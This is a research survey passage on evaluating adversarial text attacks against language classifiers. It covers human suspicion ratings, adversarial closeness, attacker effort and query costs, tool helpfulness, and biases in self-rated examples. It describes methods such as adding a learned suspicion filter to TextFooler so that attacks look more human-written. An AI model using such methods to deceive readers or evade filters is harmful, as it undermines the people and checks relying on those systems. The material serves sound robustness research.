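A yes-or-no guess doesn't distinguish mild oddities from severe ones. A dropped letter that turns "graced with" into "gaced with" could easily be a reviewer's own typing error. Another altered version of the same sentence changed "american teen comedies" to "usa childish comedies", which is harder to explain as a human mistake. To capture such differences, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) used a five-point scale in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it).

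Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave about 3,700 ratings. They rated 603 film-review sentences and four altered versions of each, made by the genetic attack, TextFooler, BAE and an attack that makes typing errors. No worker saw two versions of the same sentence within a batch.

| Text | Mean suspicion | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.05 | 17% | 61% |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 | 21% | 66% |
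| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 65% |
| Typing errors | 2.55 | 30% | 76% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 75% |
| All altered texts | 2.42 | 27% | 71% |

The share of texts counted as suspicious depends heavily on the cut-off. Readers suspected 27% of the altered texts if ratings of 4 or higher count as suspicion, and 71% if ratings of 2 or higher do. Tonni and colleagues point out that the lower cut-off gives a result closer to the 60.3% in the earlier study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. But at that cut-off, readers also suspected 61% of the unaltered texts, compared with 21.4% in the earlier study. The gap between altered and unaltered texts is about 10 points at either cut-off, while in the earlier study it was 39 points.

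Lighter edits may explain some, but probably not all, of the difference. When Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler on sentences from the same collection of film reviews, the gap was 38 points.

Noise in the ratings is another likely cause, because the more random the answers are, the closer the averages for different kinds of text will be. Three workers rated each of 315 sentences, and their scores differed from the sentence's median score by 0.61 points on average. Scores drawn at random from the study's overall mix would differ by about 0.70, so the workers agreed only a little more than they would by chance. Tonni and colleagues conclude that the workers shared some intuition about what is suspicious, but they compare 0.61 with the largest possible value, 1.33, which is a less useful comparison than chance.

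Careless workers may explain only part of the disagreement. Tonni et al. also asked three colleagues, all native speakers who did not know the purpose of the study, to rate 75 sentences, and their disagreement averaged 0.65. People seem to find it hard to judge a single film-review sentence out of context, and one person's score for one sentence is not very reliable. Averages over hundreds of sentences are more reliable, but anyone selecting individual examples needs several raters for each.

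Ratings also depend on what people expect to find. Four-fifths of the sentences were altered, but the workers in the main survey did not know that. In a second, smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told people that altered sentences outnumbered unaltered ones. The mean rating rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered text and from 2.05 to 2.42 for unaltered text. Unaltered sentences therefore looked as suspicious as altered ones had in the main survey. The attacks ranked in the same order in both surveys, so comparing ratings within a survey is much safer than comparing them between surveys.

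Eleven automatic measures of text similarity could not predict the suspicion scores. Their correlations with the scores ranged from -0.14 to 0.02, where 0 means no linear relationship. Tonni and colleagues then trained a model on the human ratings, which reached a correlation of 0.515. They added this model to TextFooler so that the attack rejected candidates with high predicted suspicion.

In one review, TextFooler changed "the skirmishes for power" to "the intermingled for power". With the new rule, it produced "the struggles for power" instead. For 23 reviews, people saw both altered versions and chose the one that seemed human-written. The majority chose the version made with the rule in 18 cases. When other raters scored the texts one at a time, mean suspicion was 2.26 with the rule and 2.61 without it. The test was small and used texts chosen because TextFooler had done badly on them.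 Forced choice is still useful for comparing two attacks, because even a rater who distrusts every text has to pick one.

### Adversarial closeness

*Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), by the same three researchers, defines adversarial closeness as how similar an altered text seems to someone who can see both versions. Workers rated pairs of original and altered texts from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different), with the changed words in colour. TextFooler produced all the altered texts. The average rating was 2.94 for 603 film-review sentences and 2.82 for 1,800 reviews from Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses.

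The film-review sentences already had suspicion scores, so Tonni and colleagues could compare these with the closeness ratings. The correlation was 0.58, which is surprisingly strong given how little the raters in either study agreed with one another. Yet 69% of the altered sentences got a 1 or 2 for suspicion and only 42% did for closeness, so many sentences passed as human-written until a reader could see what the reviewer had written.

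In a Trustpilot review praising the car-hire company Alamo, TextFooler changed the name to "lubbock", a city in Texas. Someone who reads only the altered review might take Lubbock for a local firm, but anyone who sees both versions knows that the review is now about the wrong company. By contrast, changing "a markedly inactive film" to "a markedly idling film" earned the best possible closeness score, 1, but a 4 for suspicion.

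Tonni and colleagues looked at three kinds of change they expected readers to dislike. Changed names stood out, averaging 3.12 across 100 Trustpilot reviews. In one, a customer who had imported cables "from the us and china" now imported yarn "from the us and porcelain". Reviews with the wrong form of a word averaged 2.84 and those with foreign words 2.78, both about the same as the overall average, though only 22 reviews had foreign words, too few to rule out an effect. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1% of the variation in closeness.

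The team then banned all three kinds of change, rebuilt the 449 reviews that had scored 4 or 5, and had people rate the new versions. The scores improved for 247 of them. They report that the overall average improved from 2.82 to 2.54 when they replaced a review only if its new version had scored better.

That procedure exaggerates the benefit. When ratings are this noisy, many texts with a 4 or 5 would get a better score from a second rater even if unchanged. Keeping only the improvements then guarantees a better average. To test the new rules fairly, the researchers would have needed to collect fresh ratings for the old and new versions together and count the losses as well as the gains.

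### Attacks written by large language models

Large language models can rewrite a whole text fluently, so their attacks should contain fewer phrases like "disconsolate Ribbon". It is less clear whether the rewrite still makes the same point. Tonni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Faustini and others, which found that language models often produce texts that differ significantly from the originals. Tonni and colleagues leave how people perceive these models' adversarial sentences to future work, and there is still little direct evidence from human ratings.

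In the older results, BAE and CLARE, which used small language models to choose words, sounded more natural than most attacks and changed the sentiment more often. That fits the idea that as attacks become more fluent, their main defect shifts from awkwardness to changed meaning. But BERTAttack also used a language model, and it did poorly on both suspicion and the label. Lei and colleagues' PLAT shows that an attack that replaces whole phrases can usually keep the label if its designers check for it. The shift is plausible for unchecked rewriting, but confirming it requires people to label the output.

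Rewriting also makes some of the rating tasks less useful. If nearly every word is new, raters can't sensibly mark the altered ones, and colouring the changes doesn't draw attention to any particular part of the text. The guessing task also needs new wording, since "computer-altered" does not describe a text that a model wrote from start to finish. A polished paragraph may arouse suspicion on a site where most customers write in fragments without capital letters. For a similar reason, Tonni and colleagues left out attacks that change a text's style, noting that a review in biblical English would not suit a review site.

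### When plausibility does not matter

Some adversarial text doesn't need to be plausible. *TextFlint* tests programs that label parts of speech with the sentence "There is an imponderable on the desk", which works because any English speaker can tell that "imponderable" is a noun there. Plausibility is also unnecessary in an attack on an automatic system whose input no person reads. A researcher studying such a system can leave out the plausibility rating but must keep the question about the label.

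Sometimes people do read the text, but the attacker doesn't need to convince them that it is genuine. Tonni and colleagues cite an argument by Chen and colleagues (2022) that a message meant to get past a filter for offensive content only has to remain offensive. The target will still understand an insult with strange wording.

For texts that must convince a reader, such as phishing e-mails and fake reviews, Dyrmishi and colleagues propose the suspicion rate of unaltered text as the target. That rate was 21.4% in their study, and even FGA, the attack with the lowest rate of the nine, was 25 points above it.

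## Recording the attacker's effort and the helpfulness of tools

Independent raters can't check authors' scores for their own effort and a tool's helpfulness, but researchers can compare those scores with what the authors did. Researchers can log how long authors worked, how many versions they tried and which texts they gave up on. They can also measure how often authors succeeded with and without the tool.

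### Difficulty, time, queries and money

The effort rating covers only how difficult the attack felt. One person may think hard for twenty minutes and submit two versions, while another submits forty versions in five minutes with little thought. Researchers should therefore record several costs separately:

| Cost | How to record it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported difficulty | A rating from 1 to 5 right after each text | Personal standards, and whether the attack worked |
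| Time | Software that logs active editing | Breaks, if the clock keeps running |
| Queries | A log of every version sent to the target model | Queries that the interface sends by itself |
| Money | Wages, query charges and the cost of checking the results | Local pay and the model provider's prices |

An attack can take longer to write but be easier. In their payment plan, You and Lowd expect participants to need 60 minutes for the Manual method and 90 each for Select and Saliency. With about 15 texts per method, that is four minutes per text for Manual and six for the other two. Yet in their pilot, they found attacks easier when the interface gave them the extra information. Reading a list of suggestions takes time, but it may be less tiring than thinking of words unaided.

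Difficulty ratings also need to include failed attempts, because leaving out the hard texts makes the method look easier than it is. Suppose someone tries ten texts, succeeds on four and rates each of them 2 for difficulty, then abandons six that would each have earned a 5. The average is 2.0 if only the successes count and 3.8 if all ten do.

You and Lowd want every participant to finish Auto and Manual before starting Select and Saliency, partly as training. Participants will have had practice by then, so lower effort ratings for Select and Saliency wouldn't show that the tools made the work easier. Having half the participants use Select or Saliency before Manual would let the researchers separate the tool's effect from that of practice.

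### Counting queries and minutes

Mozes and colleagues compared human and automated attacks in a 2021 study. They had 43 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers alter four film reviews each. The workers could replace only single words, and they saw RoBERTa's output for each version they submitted. The team also ran four attack programs on the same reviews, including SememePSO, which turned "waste" into "moor" in You and Lowd's example.

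| Attacker | Success rate | Queries when it succeeded | Queries when it failed | Queries per success, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 10.9 | 17.5 | 29 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 292.8 | 435.8 | 870 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 515.2 | 1,821.0 | 526 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 3,558.1 | 8,069.1 | 16,600 |
| SememePSO | 100.0% | 140,956.3 | n/a | 141,000 |

The last column adds the queries used in failed attacks to the published averages. BAE failed about 1.3 times for every success, at 436 queries per failure, which brings its total to roughly 870 queries per success. BAE appears to need fewer queries than TextFooler when only successes are counted, but more when failures are included. The totals are approximate because the published query averages cover only texts that kept their original sentiment.

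People used far fewer queries than any program, and Mozes and colleagues conclude that people are much more efficient. But the figure of 10.9 queries leaves out those used to colour the words in the interface, one for each word. The review in the paper's picture of the interface has about 60 words, so colouring it once takes about 60 queries. If the software recalculated the colours for each of eleven versions, the total would be more than 650, which exceeds TextFooler's average.

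The figure of 17.5 queries per failure also depends on the study's rules. Workers had to submit at least 15 versions of each review before moving on, so we can't tell when they would have given up on their own. Mozes and colleagues warn that comparing the success rates of people and programs may mislead, since nobody can ask a person to try thousands of versions. For a fairer test, they suggest limiting the programs to as many attempts as people make.

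Workers took 111 minutes on average for the four reviews, although the researchers had expected under an hour. The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 120 minutes. Because this is larger than the average, a few very long times probably pulled the average up. Some workers may have left the page open while doing something else. The median would be a better guide to how long a typical worker took.

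Taken at face value, 111 minutes is about 28 minutes per review. Only about half the attacks succeeded, so each success took about 57 minutes. Independent raters found that 58% of the successes kept the original sentiment, so each usable example took about 98 minutes. The rule about 15 versions inflates this figure, because people had to keep working after they had succeeded.

Each person received $12.40, or at most $3.10 per review, so a usable example cost at most about $11 in wages. For programs, the queries may cost money instead. At a hypothetical price of $1 per thousand queries, a typical TextFooler success would cost about 52 cents and a typical SememePSO success $141.

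The most important measure of effort depends on the attacker's situation. If a website blocks an account after twenty rejected posts, SememePSO is useless, however little its queries cost. An attacker with a private copy of the model can make as many queries as their computer can handle, and may care only about working time.

### Keeping effort out of the quality score

Suppose two examples each score 4 for grammar, plausibility and helpfulness, but the first scores 1 for effort and the second scores 5. Averaging all four ratings gives 3.25 for the first and 4.25 for the second, a full point more only because the second was harder to make.

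An effort rating depends on the target model as well as the text, even if the scale is reversed so that 5 means easiest. If a writer fools a weak model on the first try but needs an hour to arrive at the same text when attacking a stronger model, the text gets a worse score against the stronger model. High effort counts against an attack method, but it also suggests that the target model is hard to fool. For a similar reason, AI safety evaluators sometimes measure a system's robustness by the hours experts needed to break its safeguards.

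To compare attack methods, researchers should keep the target model the same and give each method similar texts. To compare models, they should keep the method and the attackers' skill the same. In both cases, they should record effort in its own column, especially because people may think more highly of a text they worked hard on.

### Asking six questions about workload

A single effort rating can't show why a task was hard. The most common alternative is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. NASA describes its score as a weighted average of six ratings. Aviation researchers used it first, and it has since spread to hospitals, control rooms and classrooms, according to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025).

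In the full version, people also go through all 15 possible pairs of items and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. An item's weight is the number of times they chose it. For someone who has just altered a review, the invented results might look like this:

| Item | What it covers here | Rating (0 to 100) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking of words and guessing how the model will react | 80 | 5 |
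| Physical demand | Typing and clicking | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 40 | 1 |
| Performance | How poorly the person thinks the attack went | 60 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work for that result | 75 | 4 |
| Frustration | Irritation, such as at useless suggestions | 70 | 3 |

The plain average of the six ratings is 55. The weighted average, which is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, is 71. Much of the gap comes from physical demand, which lowers the plain average but has no weight in the weighted one. Leaving it out would raise the plain average to 65, but that score would not be comparable with scores from studies that used all six items.

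Many researchers skip the weighting to save time. MeasuringU, a site about usability research, reports that studies have had mixed results on whether the weighted or unweighted version detects differences better. For rating attacks, the six separate answers are probably more useful than either total. If a new tool lowers mental demand but raises frustration, an average could stay the same and hide both changes.

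*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006), a survey of 550 studies, describes the questionnaire as reasonably easy to use and reliably sensitive to the differences that experimenters care about. Hart designed it for use during a task or right after it. That favours asking after each method rather than once at the end of a session, when people may mix the methods up.

The TLX is popular, but it scores 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing scales, according to HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a collection of questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction. One item it fails requires testing the first set of questions on at least ten people per question.

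The six answers are still opinions, so a researcher needs the logs as well. Asking all six questions after each of 15 texts would take 90 answers per method, which would tire people and add to the workload the questionnaire is meant to measure. A reasonable compromise would be to ask for a single difficulty rating after each text and give the full questionnaire once per method.

### Testing whether a tool helps

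The helpfulness rating used by You and Lowd works best for comparing Select with Saliency, since Auto and Manual offer little or no help to rate. The rating records people's opinions of a tool, but measuring the tool's effect requires comparing their results with and without it.

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison for question answering. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a short Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. They earned a bonus for each valid question that the target model, ELECTRA, answered wrongly. Some workers had a generative annotation assistant, a language model that suggested questions for them to accept, edit or ignore. In some versions, it also suggested the answer.

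The team assigned workers at random to one of twenty set-ups and collected 2,000 validated questions from each. Three other workers checked every question, so a question that was merely unanswerable didn't count as a success. In four of the set-ups, workers were trying to fool the model with these results:

| Help for the worker | Median time per question | Valid questions that fooled the model | Time per valid success |
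|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 4,863 seconds |
| Suggested questions about which the target model was unsure | 72.1 seconds | 5.20% | 1,776 seconds |
| Suggested answers, and the questions the assistant rated most likely | 38.5 seconds | 5.63% | 988 seconds |
| Suggested answers, and questions the target model answered badly | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 668 seconds |

Time per question is a poor measure of helpfulness on its own. The assistant in the second row slowed workers down by about 17% but nearly tripled their success rate, so each valid success took about 30 minutes instead of 81. The assistant in the last row cut this to 11 minutes. Someone who looked only at time per question would have rejected the assistant in the second row and ranked the one in the third row above the one in the fourth.

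The last column can't be calculated from the two before it. Dividing 61.5 seconds by 1.86% gives about 3,300 seconds, well below the published 4,863. Bartolo and colleagues don't explain the difference, but a median doesn't reflect how long the slowest questions took. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by dividing the total time spent on all attempts, including abandoned ones, by the number of valid examples.

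In the last row, the assistant did part of the attack by trying its questions on the target model beforehand and offering workers the ones with the worst answers first. The 9.46% therefore measures the worker and the assistant together, and the workers' times leave out the assistant's queries. To find out what the worker added, researchers would also need to test the assistant's suggestions unedited, as You and Lowd's Auto method does with the output of an attack program.

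How often people use a tool doesn't show whether it helps. Workers asked for 0.87 suggestions per question when the software chose suggestions that the model answered badly, and 0.67 when it chose the most likely suggestions. They may have found the harder suggestions more useful, or they may have needed more tries to get a good one.

Counting accepted suggestions has a different flaw, which is that it can miss help the tool gave. The person who wrote "Pabst cheap beer" rejected the program's word "disconsolate" but changed the text at the spot the program had found, and a log of accepted words would not record that help.

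A tool can also be more useful for one purpose than for another. The assistant in the last row produced the most successes of the four, but the one in the third row gave better training data. Models trained on its questions scored 40.3 on a difficult set written to fool BERT, compared with 36.2 for the other assistant. A general question about helpfulness would hide such a difference, so the question should specify a purpose, such as finding words that fool the model or keeping the review's meaning.

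### How people misjudge their own speed

A trial with programmers shows that opinions about a tool can differ greatly from its measured effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

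Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it wasn't.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, since their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about how long the same tasks would have taken without the tool, which they never got to see. Someone who has just altered a review using Saliency hasn't seen how the same task would have gone without it either, so they may misjudge whether the colours made it easier, even if they can tell whether it was harder than the previous review.

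The developers also reported the measured times themselves, although Becker and colleagues checked them against screen recordings. Random assignment distinguished the trial from an opinion survey, but the tasks assigned to AI still happened to be somewhat harder, which led to an unadjusted difference of 34% between tasks with and without AI. The team adjusted for this using predictions the developers made before the tasks were assigned. Researchers who study attacks could likewise ask participants how hard each text looks before assigning a method.

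Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, though the evidence was too mixed to show whether they had traded speed for ease. This possibility affects how to interpret helpfulness ratings, because a participant could honestly give a 5 to a tool that made the work slower but more pleasant. Separate questions about whether the tool made the work easier and whether it made the work faster would distinguish the two, and researchers could check the answers about speed against the logs.

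The 19% slowdown applies to tools from early 2025 and to experts working on familiar code, so it is not a current estimate for programmers in general. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 of the original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
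| Follow-up, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later ranges include zero, and METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the figures show, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were missing. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this selection problem worse.

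*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged in the follow-up. The estimate went from 19% longer to 18% shorter. The reviewers may have overlooked the minus sign in front of the 18, which is easy to do when a negative number stands for a speedup.

Attack studies can avoid some of METR's difficulties because the researcher can assign the texts instead of letting participants choose them. But people who are used to writing with a language model may still give up sooner without one, so researchers should report abandoned texts separately for each method. Logging time is also more important when participants use AI agents, because some of METR's developers did other work while an agent was running and then found it hard to say how long the task took.

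A tool that helps one person can also create work for someone else. *Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains from AI persisted while review times and bugs grew several times faster. An attack tool could similarly create work for raters by producing fluent examples that they have to reject for changing the label, so the effort recorded for each usable example should include the raters' time.

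People's answers also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast, but three questions about the value of their work gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected this gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. The respondents were volunteers reporting their own beliefs, so the survey can't show that either figure is right. An attack tool could produce a similar gap if it let someone make thirty examples in an hour that all exploited the same weakness in the model.

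## What goes wrong when authors rate their own examples

Before recruiting participants, You and Lowd tested their system themselves. They made 532 adversarial examples from film-review sentences with the four methods and scored them for grammar and plausibility. On average, examples that a person had written or edited scored higher on both than the attack program's unaided output. You and Lowd call the difference obvious and expect the full study to show it too.

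The difference may be real, since a person can refuse to write "disconsolate Ribbon beer", while an attack program keeps whatever flips the label and passes its filters. But the human-made texts would probably have scored higher in this pilot even if they were no better. The raters had written those texts themselves. They also knew which method had produced each text, because they had just used it. And they had proposed the hypothesis being tested, that human help leads to better grammar and more sensible meaning.

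These problems affect some comparisons more than others. When comparing Manual with Select, the raters had helped produce both sets of texts, so favouring their own work would raise both scores. Their expectations could still favour Select, since the paper argues that people do better with an algorithm's help than without it.

The error bars on the published averages don't account for any of this. They reflect how much scores vary from one example to the next, so if the same two researchers made another 500 examples, the error bars would shrink but any bias they share would remain the same size.

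*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the same problem for software that judges attacks on language models. If the software makes different errors on two equally vulnerable systems, their scores can differ. In the paper's worked example, two systems with the same true rate of successful attacks get average scores of 0.60 and 0.46.

An author who rates both kinds of text is a judge of this sort. Suppose half of the human-made texts and half of the program's texts are good. The author accepts 90% of their own good texts and 30% of their own bad ones, but only 80% of the program's good texts and 10% of its bad ones. Then 60% of the human-made texts pass and 45% of the program's do, even though the two sets are equally good.

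You and Lowd write that self-evaluation "can be very subjective". They planned to use crowd workers but report no ratings from them, so the size of the bias in the pilot is unknown.

The full study does not seem to have appeared. As of September 2026, the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on computational linguistics, listed three papers on its author page for *Wencong You*, none of which is the full study, though it could exist elsewhere, such as in a thesis. The latest of the three, *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023), had seven crowd workers judge each of nearly 1,200 texts. But it concerns attacks that tamper with a model's training data, and the workers judged whether texts were positive or negative, so it can't replace the full study.

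### Reasons to rate one's own text too highly

Psychologists call the tendency to judge oneself too favourably self-enhancement. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning gave 84 students at Cornell University a test of English grammar and asked how they compared with their classmates. On average, the students placed their grammar ability at the 71st percentile, although the true average has to be about the 50th. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 10th percentile on average but placed their ability at the 67th.

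Part of that second result is a statistical effect of luck in test scores. The bottom quarter includes students who had a bad day and whose estimates were less wrong than they look. But luck can't explain why the class as a whole guessed too high. For grammar ratings, the main worry is that someone who doesn't know a rule will break it when writing and then miss the error when rating.

People also value things more when they have made them themselves, which Norton, Mochon and Ariely called *The IKEA Effect* (2012). In one experiment, people folded origami cranes and frogs and then bid an average of 23 cents to keep them. People who had folded nothing bid 5 cents for the same pieces and 27 cents for pieces by experts, so the makers valued their amateur work almost as highly as others valued expert work.

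The makers also expected other people to agree with them, so asking authors to guess how a stranger would rate their text may not remove the bias. In another experiment, the effect disappeared when people failed to finish what they were building or had to take it apart. If the same holds for adversarial text, authors would overrate their successful attacks more than the ones they abandoned.

People can rate a text higher when they believe it took more effort, even if they did not write it. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Kruger and colleagues told people that a poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on a poem, then asked them to rate it. Those told 18 hours rated it higher. Effort influenced ratings more when quality was hard to judge, as it often is for a single sentence from a film review. A replication by Ziano and colleagues (2023) had mixed results, so the effect may be weaker than the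 original experiments suggest. In their pilot, You and Lowd reported that the human-made examples took more effort, so this effect would also have favoured those examples. Independent raters should not learn how long a text took to make.

Authors also know what they meant, so they are badly placed to predict where a reader will stumble. For her doctoral research at Stanford in 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and predict how often a listener would name the song. They predicted 50%, but listeners named only 3 songs out of 120. The tappers heard the melody in their heads and couldn't imagine hearing only the taps, a difficulty known as the curse of knowledge. Similarly, the person who wrote "Pabst cheap beer" knows that Pabst is a brand of beer and that the original praised it, but a reader who knows neither may stumble over the phrase.

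The same familiarity makes errors harder to see. Daneman and Stainton (1993) found that students caught fewer errors in their own essays than in essays that were new to them. An author who has replaced one word will probably check that word carefully but may miss an error the change causes next to it, as when replacing "bad" with "awful" turns "a bad idea" into "a awful idea". Mozes and colleagues found that 34.7% of the reviews their workers altered had more detected grammar errors than the originals.

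Payment can lead authors to overrate their examples even when they know better. If researchers pay a bonus for good examples and let authors decide which ones are good, authors can earn more by rating generously. You and Lowd avoided this in their plan for the full study, where the three participants with the best examples get double pay but crowd workers judge the quality. A worker who can move on as soon as an attack succeeds also has a reason to call a doubtful case a success to save time, whatever the bonus depends on.

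### Reasons to rate it too low

An author knows which word changed, and an odd word is more noticeable to someone who remembers what it replaced. In the work by Tonni and colleagues, many altered sentences passed as human-written until readers saw the originals. An author always has the original in mind, so they may rate the altered text as less plausible than a stranger would.

People who are hiding something also tend to overestimate how visible it is. In *The Illusion of Transparency* (1998), Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec had people take turns answering questions in front of a small group, with one person lying in each round. The liars expected about half of the others to identify them, but only about a quarter did. Someone who has planted "cheap" in a review to fool a model may likewise expect every reader to spot it.

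Skilled writers may also be harder on themselves. The top quarter of Kruger and Dunning's students scored at the 89th percentile in grammar but placed their ability at the 72nd. You and Lowd expected some of their roughly 54 participants to be experts in linguistics or language processing, and these experts might rate their own texts more strictly than a crowd worker would.

Authors can overrate their own text on some questions and underrate it on others. They will probably overrate how clear it is and how well it keeps the original meaning, because they know that meaning. They may underrate how natural it looks. A researcher who finds a bias of half a point in grammar ratings therefore can't subtract half a point from the plausibility ratings.

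### How self-ratings compare with tests and other people's marks

Mabe and West (1982) combined 55 studies of people rating their own abilities and found an average correlation of 0.29 with measures such as test scores and grades. Zell and Krizan (2014) pooled 22 meta-analyses and also found a correlation of 0.29. At that level, self-ratings account for about 8% of the variation in measured performance.

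Correlation reflects how similarly two sets of ratings order people, so it doesn't show whether people rate themselves too high. If everyone added a full point to an accurate rating, the correlation would still be perfect. Heidemeier and Moser (2009) examined both correlation and overrating for job performance. Employees' self-ratings correlated at 0.22 with their supervisors' ratings and were about a third of a standard deviation higher, which would be about a third of a point on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.

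Students marking their own work are a closer match to authors rating their own adversarial text, because they are also judging something they produced. Falchikov and Boud (1989) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the marks students gave themselves and the marks their teachers gave. Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000) found an average correlation of 0.69 between marks from fellow students and marks from teachers. The two meta-analyses cover different studies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But fellow students usually have no more training than the student who wrote the work, so the gap suggests that work is easier to judge for people who didn't write it.

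None of these people got feedback from a target model. Someone who writes an adversarial example learns at once whether the model's label flipped. This should make them better at judging that part of the task, but it doesn't help them judge grammar or label preservation.

### Claims to have fooled a model

Most direct evidence about people who write adversarial text comes from projects that collect difficult examples for training and testing models. The writers try to fool a model, and other people check the examples that seem to succeed. The validated error rate is the share of all examples that fooled the model and passed this check.

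*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known of these projects. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a short passage and received a target label: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. They wrote a sentence that fit the label, hoping the model would predict a different one. One worker, given a passage about a journalist's assassination and the label "definitely correct", wrote that another individual had "laid waste to" the journalist. The model failed to recognize the idiom and predicted "neither".

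Two other workers then labelled each sentence that had fooled the model, and a third decided if they disagreed. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, ran a similar project with questions about photographs, such as how many cartoon drawings are on a cat's tie. The table shows how many apparent successes survived in each project, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

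| Examples | Apparent model errors | Validated model errors | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, round 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| Nie and colleagues, round 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
| Nie and colleagues, round 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |
| Nie and colleagues, all rounds | 18.54% | 9.52% | 51% |
| Sheng and colleagues | 43.71% | 37.69% | 86% |

The second column measures different things in the two projects. Sheng and colleagues asked workers to report whether the model's answer was wrong, so the 43.71% is self-reported. Nie and colleagues used software that counted an error whenever the model's label differed from the target label. Their workers never rated their own success, but by submitting a sentence they vouched that the target label fitted it.

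Most of the 49% that failed in *Adversarial NLI* could come from the way these projects select examples rather than from authors exaggerating. Suppose workers write 1,000 sentences and mislabel 50 of them by honest mistake. If the model labels 90% of the other 950 correctly, it makes 95 real errors. It will also disagree with most of the 50 wrong labels, and those disagreements look like successes too. About a third of the apparent successes are then the workers' mistakes, although only 5% of the sentences were mislabeled. A better model that labels 98% of the 950 correctly makes only 19 real errors, and the workers' mistakes then make up 72% of the apparent successes.

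The results for the three rounds fit this explanation. The model got stronger after the first round, and validated errors fell from about 18 to 8 or 9 per 100 examples. Apparent errors that failed the check fell much less, from about 11 to 9 per 100. The workers' labels were therefore no worse in the later rounds, although a larger share of their apparent successes failed the check.

Mistakes by the checkers probably explain only a small part of the loss. If each of three checkers agrees with a correct label 90% of the time, and they err independently, at least two will agree with the label on 97% of the correct examples. They would reject half of the correct examples only if each checker agreed with a correct label just half the time. But the people who write for these projects try to write subtle examples, and several checkers may make the same mistake on a subtle example.

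Nie and colleagues discouraged doubtful labels by paying a bonus only for errors that the checkers had confirmed. But their rules also gave a worker in a hurry a reason to report that the model was wrong, because the job ended as soon as the model's label differed from the target. Otherwise the worker had to keep trying, up to ten times in the later rounds. Sheng and colleagues' workers had a similar incentive, since they could stop once they reported a success and otherwise had to try at least ten questions, unless they skipped the image.

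Even so, the drop from 43.71% to 37.69% doesn't prove that these workers overclaimed. The checkers also rejected questions that nobody could answer from the picture, including some where the model's answer may well have been wrong. More importantly, they checked only claimed successes and didn't look for ones that workers had failed to claim, so any mistake they found lowered the rate.

Suppose the model is wrong on 400 of 1,000 questions, and workers misjudge 10% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. They claim 360 real errors and 60 false ones, so the claimed rate is 42%. The checkers confirm only the 360 real errors, so the validated rate is 36%. This looks much like the published result, even though the workers have no bias and the true rate is 40%. To measure overclaiming, researchers would also have to check a sample of the attempts that authors called failures.

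*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reported validated error rates for four tasks on a public platform for this kind of data collection. The rates were 33.24% for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 33.74% for answering questions, 35.00% for sentiment and 43.90% for hate speech. The paper did not include the unvalidated rates, so the share of claimed errors that failed validation is unknown.

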